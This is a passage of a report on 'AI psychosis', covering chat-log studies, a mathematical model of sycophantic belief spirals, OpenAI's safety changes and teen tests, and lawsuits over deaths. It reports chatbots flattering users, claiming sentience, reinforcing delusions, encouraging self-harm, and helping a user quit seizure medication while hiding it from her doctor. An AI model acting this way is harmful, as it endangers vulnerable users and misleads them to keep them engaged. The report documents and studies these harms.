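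The other objection is to the word "psychosis". Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that most reported cases involve delusions, while hallucinations and disordered thinking are rare. They worry that a new diagnosis based mainly on press reports and individual cases could become established too early and stigmatise patients. But a recognised name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help regulators count cases. They consider the closest analogy to be *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion, and Alexander makes the same comparison.

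Psychiatrist John Torous and his colleagues sort cases by the role AI plays in the delusion rather than using a single label, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). AI can be the catalyst, the amplifier, the co-author or merely the object of the delusion, as when someone believes the television is talking to them. The Vanderbilt raters used these categories and put 64% of their AI psychosis cases under "amplifier", meaning the chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had.

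The opening of the November article makes a stronger claim than its case count can support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a company turning a dial and inadvertently destabilising some users' minds "is essentially what happened at OpenAI this year". The hospital records and the psychiatrists' accounts make this claim plausible if "destabilise" includes making an existing illness worse. The evidence is much thinner if it means making healthy people mentally ill, and Alexander's six cases suggest that this is the rarest kind of case.

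An illness that starts earlier or becomes worse because of a chatbot is still a harm, so it is not much of a defence for OpenAI that some users were already vulnerable. Altman wrote that the serious problems affected a very small percentage of users "in mentally fragile states", but a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people.

### What the chat logs contain

Most of the evidence so far is somebody's summary of a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The participants came through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, and had a language model apply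 them to every message. When they checked 560 of the model's decisions, 78% matched the majority view of human raters.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The researchers coded 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

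Users and the chatbot seem to have influenced each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The chatbot responded inconsistently to the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

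Moore and colleagues had no ordinary conversations for comparison and left out logs that showed no delusions, so their study cannot show that chatbots flatter people more in delusional spirals than in everyday use. They also coded restating what the user has just said as a form of sycophancy. This code covers 36% of the chatbots' messages, but good therapists restate what people say too. The link between flirting and longer conversations may exist only because people who are already attached to a chatbot both flirt more and stay longer. Some participants had already featured in news stories, so the study is not a fully independent check on the press.

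A larger collection of reports has similar limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project and found delusional beliefs in 55%. About half the reports came from relatives, partners or friends. Only 5.9% of all reports mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the low figure isn't strong evidence against earlier illness. Among people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis. Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. This fits the GPT-4o updates, but the form opened only that August, so recent episodes were probably more likely to appear.

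### How a sycophantic chatbot could mislead a careful reasoner

Chandra and colleagues asked whether flattery could produce a false belief in someone who reasons perfectly. They built a mathematical model in which a user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. In this example vaccines are safe, and the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are.

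Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picking each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just stated.
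4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An undecided user who gets twelve more replies supporting the false view than the true one becomes over 99% confident in the false view, because 1.5¹² is about 130. This process can start by chance, when a few misleading replies make the user more likely to voice the false view. The sycophantic chatbot then supplies more evidence for it.

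The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user passed 99%. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the user passed 99% significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

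They then tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true evidence caused fewer spirals, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to mention. The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might flatter her and let her estimate how much it did. This reduced spirals a lot, and very heavy flattery became less effective because she noticed it, but moderate flattery still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did. Even with both remedies together, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of the replies were sycophantic.

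The model counters the argument that only irrational or sick people could fall for this, but it does not show how many people do. In the first version, the user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so a fairer test is the version in which she knows it isn't. She also has no other source of information in any version, whereas real people have friends, doctors and other chatbots. Brooks lost faith in his discoveries after consulting another chatbot. The model also covers only belief, while real episodes often involve sleeplessness, drugs or mania.

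### How people received the reporting

Becker's, a publication for managers in mental health care, soon covered the January article. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* credits Valentino-DeVries and Hill with uncovering "something disquieting", and also discusses a paper in JAMA Psychiatry that advises therapists to ask about chatbots. Psychiatrists had suggested this before. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* (2025), Keith Sakata recommends asking about AI use just as one would ask about alcohol or sleep. Chandra and colleagues cite the November article when they explain how training on users' approval leads to sycophancy.

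The best-known sceptics were writing about the wider coverage. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Masley (2025) argued that the numbers didn't support reports of a mass movement of deluded users. His essay came out before either of the two articles. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in its newsletter item *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that AI psychosis had affected very few people "as far as anyone knows".

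A few dozen cases among hundreds of millions of users do not amount to an epidemic, as the sceptics say, but even a small rate can mean many people. If Alexander's strict estimate held for all 800 million weekly users, about 8,000 people a year with no known risk factor would become psychotic after using a chatbot. This calculation is crude because his survey covered his readers' friends and relatives, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

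The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a good reason to check the newspaper's reporting against other evidence. The Vanderbilt researchers and the UCSF doctors, who have no part in the lawsuit, also describe patients whose delusions a chatbot reinforced.

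## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT and what the lawsuits allege

By the time Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their November 2025 article, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, introduced parental controls and started searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. Users and bereaved families had filed at least eight lawsuits against the company. Tests suggest the newer models handle a crisis better than GPT-4o did, but testers have found that ChatGPT can miss danger that builds slowly and responds poorly when the user's problem is ChatGPT itself.

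### GPT-5 and the first tests

The biggest change came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that an October update was meant to help the model recognise users in distress and calm those conversations. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, an idea that had lapsed after the study with MIT.

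That October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab worked on the comparison, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, rather than just a generic recommendation to call a crisis hotline. But she said it could not detect harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

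The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also tested GPT-5, using conversations that imitated mental health crises. It found a significant improvement, but GPT-5 still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

Both weaknesses matter for the people in the Times's reporting. Allan Brooks's delusion developed over three weeks, and few of his messages would have looked alarming on their own, so a model can do well on a test of single messages and still respond badly to someone like him.

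Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that experts agree GPT-5 is safer. That is fair as a comparison with GPT-4o, but Common Sense Media (2025) still rated the updated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers on 23 October. Three weeks later, in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), it gave chatbots in general its worst rating, "Unacceptable", for teenagers seeking that kind of support. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media described "systematic failures" with conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

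### The demand for a friendlier chatbot

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began making ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which would reverse the ban it had imposed on developers in 2021. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it announced the feature before it had their answer.

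A chatbot can be warm and still tell users that they are wrong, so friendliness isn't the same as sycophancy. But when users can choose, those who most need correction may pick the option least likely to provide it. GPT-4o also remained available for six months after GPT-5 replaced it as the default, so people who kept using it did not benefit from GPT-5's improvements. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, according to Cara (2026) in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*.

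### Searching conversations for signs of danger

OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors users. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and trained staff read flagged conversations in context. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. It may also alert parents if their teenager shows signs of acute distress and their accounts are linked. OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify.

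Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. More reviewers would mean more strangers reading private conversations, which some users already object to. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action by two users who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy by letting outside companies review conversations without consent.

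In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a way for ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model trained for the task writes when a conversation contains something relevant to safety. ChatGPT can use the notes later if a serious concern arises. For example, if a user talks on Monday about wanting to die and on Thursday asks an ambiguous question about medicines, the question might look harmless by itself, but the note would give ChatGPT a reason to be careful. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise ordinary chats.

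OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. Within one long conversation, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, graders gave the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

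These gains address the weakness Vasan described, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting figures. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The notes also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user who is slowly becoming convinced that he has broken the world's encryption might not trigger one.

### ChatGPT for Teens

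On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer and repeated the tests after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), used more than 4,000 prompts in all and is the most detailed outside test of these safeguards described here. The report rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

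Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play, and the clinicians who reviewed its replies judged much of the advice sound. Before the tests, three psychiatrists had chosen 201 prompts that ChatGPT should answer with a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. Its replies to these prompts changed as follows.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
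|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave at least one crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. It had missed almost as many before the launch, and the difference was three percentage points, or about six prompts. Hotline referrals fell by more, from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm.

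The institute cannot tell whether the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. It also did not check how consistently its testers scored the replies. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its own, larger data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI looked at real use and the institute tested a fixed set of prompts.

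The test of parental alerts produced the sharpest disagreement. Testers played teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, for up to an hour. They disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few exchanges, and no parent account received an alert. The institute received only four alerts in its wider tests, all on accounts it had used for weeks, and one arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager has just said.

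OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that the testers had not waited long enough. That could explain some of the missing alerts, and it is consistent with older accounts having produced them. But the institute's head, Tom Siegel, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The institute has not published how many. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because of an emergency would probably assume that the alerts work immediately.

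Break reminders were rare too. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT apparently bases the reminders on the length of one chat rather than the time a teenager spends on the app.

Age checks are meant to catch teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI estimates a user's age from the age they give and from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. The testers spent seven days behaving like young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged that they were 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI says the process can take up to two weeks and deliberately doesn't rely on a single statement, so a seven-day test can't show that it fails. The company says it gives such users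 some extra protection in the meantime.

The weakness the MIT lab had found in GPT-5 was still visible a year later. When a tester wrote about having friends who thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person seemed to pose a risk, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

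Another incident recalls how GPT-4o became sycophantic. A tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses they preferred. A user in that state may well prefer the reply that confirms the delusion. OpenAI says it has limited the influence of user feedback on training, but there is little reason to collect that feedback during a crisis.

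The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates. It says the funders have no control over its results.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August, alleging that ChatGPT was to blame and that OpenAI had released an unsafe product.

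OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to help more than 100 times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but they found that it discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and gave him practical help in its final messages.

These accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still undo that advice in its other replies. The number of referrals therefore cannot settle the case. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is close to what the family's account of Adam's conversations suggests.

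### The lawsuits that followed

By mid-November 2025, plaintiffs had filed seven more lawsuits. Four came from the families of people who had died: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. The other three plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm to themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked California's courts to handle these seven cases together with the Raines'.

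Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February. OpenAI had supported the request, while Adam's father had opposed it. The order paused all twelve existing cases, including the Raine case, the oldest, until the courts had assigned a judge to coordinate them. The order did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

One of the twelve concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, the ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court and, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), also named Microsoft. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his beliefs that he had computer chips in his brain and that his mother was trying to kill him.

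OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second case because the first raised similar issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm himself was not necessarily the same question as whether it led to his mother's death. The ruling lets both cases continue without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death.

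Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a newer case, in which a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits. One is by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after what the lawyers call months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. The absence of another known cause would make it harder for OpenAI to use the usual argument about existing illness, though it does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

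The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued later that month. Wan had lost her job at Amazon and worried that the side effects of her seizure medication would spoil her job interviews. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to her doctor, but it also drew up a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and advised her not to mention the plan at an appointment. When she declined a blood test that would have shown the drug's level falling, it allegedly praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". She died around 12 February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents accuse ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence.

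OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Cara reports that Wan had largely used GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew the day after she probably died. The statement is therefore true but a weak defence, because OpenAI had offered a safer default for six months and still kept the old model available.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

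The plaintiffs use several legal theories. Under strict liability for a defective design, they must show that ChatGPT's design was unsafe and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. For negligence, they must show that OpenAI was careless, for example by releasing a model after too little testing. For failure to warn, they must show that OpenAI did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about.

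In their November 2025 petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed features they consider defective, including sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and a tendency to keep conversations going. The Times's account of the HH release is most relevant to negligence, since it describes managers overriding the doubts of their expert testers. But HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases will depend on how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o as a whole.

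OpenAI could argue that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service rather than a product. The company's filings describe it as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a US law that protects online services from claims over content posted by others. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

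In 2025, a federal court in Florida considered similar arguments in a lawsuit that a mother filed in 2024 against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The court treated the chatbot as a product because her claims concerned specific design features. It was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The decision allowed much of the case to proceed, but it came at an early stage and does not bind California's courts.

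It is harder to determine whether OpenAI could have built something safer. Nobody writes a language model's replies line by line, so it may be difficult to trace a harmful answer to a particular design choice. Still, OpenAI withdrew HH within days and later made GPT-5 less validating, which is evidence that it could reduce the behaviour when it decided to.

In another case, a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As the company monitors more conversations, it may find the first argument harder to make.

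Causation remains the main difficulty, as it was for reporters and doctors. But a court has to decide only what happened to one person, not how common such harm is, and it can order both sides to hand over chat logs, medical records and internal messages that reporters may never see.

### What the reporting changed

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, added parental controls in September and updated ChatGPT's handling of distress in October. The Raines and the seven other plaintiffs had also sued before the November article was published, so it can't have prompted those changes or lawsuits. When OpenAI described its newer safeguards in April and May 2026, it credited psychiatrists, psychologists and other experts, and did not mention the Times. The 42 attorneys general who demanded records in June 2026 asked about sycophancy and user retention, both central to the article, but that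 overlap doesn't show that the article led to their demand.

The effect of the earlier story about Allan Brooks is easier to trace. Kashmir Hill put Brooks in touch with Steven Adler, who acknowledges this in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). Adler studied the transcript and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He used the case to recommend changes that AI companies should make, including stopping chatbots from misleading users about what they can do.
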